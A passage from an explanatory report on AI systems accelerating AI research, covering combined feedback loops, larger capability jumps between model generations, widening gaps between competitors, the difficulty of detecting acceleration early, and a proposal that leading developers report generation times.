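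Several loops could also sustain acceleration together even if none could alone. Burtsev shows this for companies that learn from one another. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large at each of them. Each company alone has an *R* of 0.6, so its feedback fades, but together they have an *R* of 1.2, so the feedback grows. The same arithmetic should apply to different loops within one company, so a developer can't rule out acceleration by measuring each loop separately.

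### Larger jumps between models

If research speeds up but generations stay long, more progress accumulates before each new model. Algorithms now become about three times as efficient each year, and the table assumes that they improve ten times as fast as that.

| Generation time | Progress between models, at today's pace | Gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 months | 16-fold |
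| 1 month | 10 months | 2.5-fold |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 1.2-fold |

At today's pace, three months of progress makes algorithms about 1.3 times as efficient. If research ran ten times as fast but each generation still took three months, each model's algorithms would be 16 times as efficient as the previous model's. The developer would have as long as before to study each model, but much less experience with models nearly as capable as the next one. Testing unfinished versions during training could provide some of that experience.

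Ord considers such jumps one of the main dangers of AI improving AI, because society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, he compares this with cars and guns, which people first encountered in weaker forms. Making five years of progress in one year could skip the failures that would otherwise have led to regulation or safety improvements.

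Shorter generations make these jumps smaller but can widen the gap between competitors. In the worked example with a one-month floor, a rival that follows the same path six months behind the leader has 1/27 of the leader's capability at month 12 and 1/729 at month 24. If every generation took six months, the rival would have 1/3 of the leader's capability on both dates.

Ruling out a singularity doesn't make the process safe. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

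### Recognising the pattern early

The worked example is the same with or without a one-month floor until month 10.5. An observer who had seen generations of 6, 3 and 1.5 months couldn't tell from those figures whether the next would take three weeks or a month. Ord notes more generally that both conditions in his theorem concern the whole future series, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what comes next.

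Acceleration takes time to detect. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate of progress and how much it would speed up. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10%, their formula and Chan and colleagues' parameters imply that this observer needs about 29 improvements to distinguish accelerating from steady progress with a 5% error rate. Those improvements take about 11 months on average, by which time software is 16 times as efficient and the singularity in their basic model, which has no training delay, is about six months away. Real observers would need more evidence, especially if they could see only finished models.

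The choice of measure causes another problem. The 43 million-fold gain in the worked example would be 16 equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and it isn't clear which scale better describes intelligence. The theorem gives the same answer for both, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI system that makes one mistake in every 1,000 tasks averages 1,000 tasks between mistakes. If it stops making mistakes, that average becomes infinite, although its reliability has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this.

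Generation time is easier to define, and developers already know how long their own generations take. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
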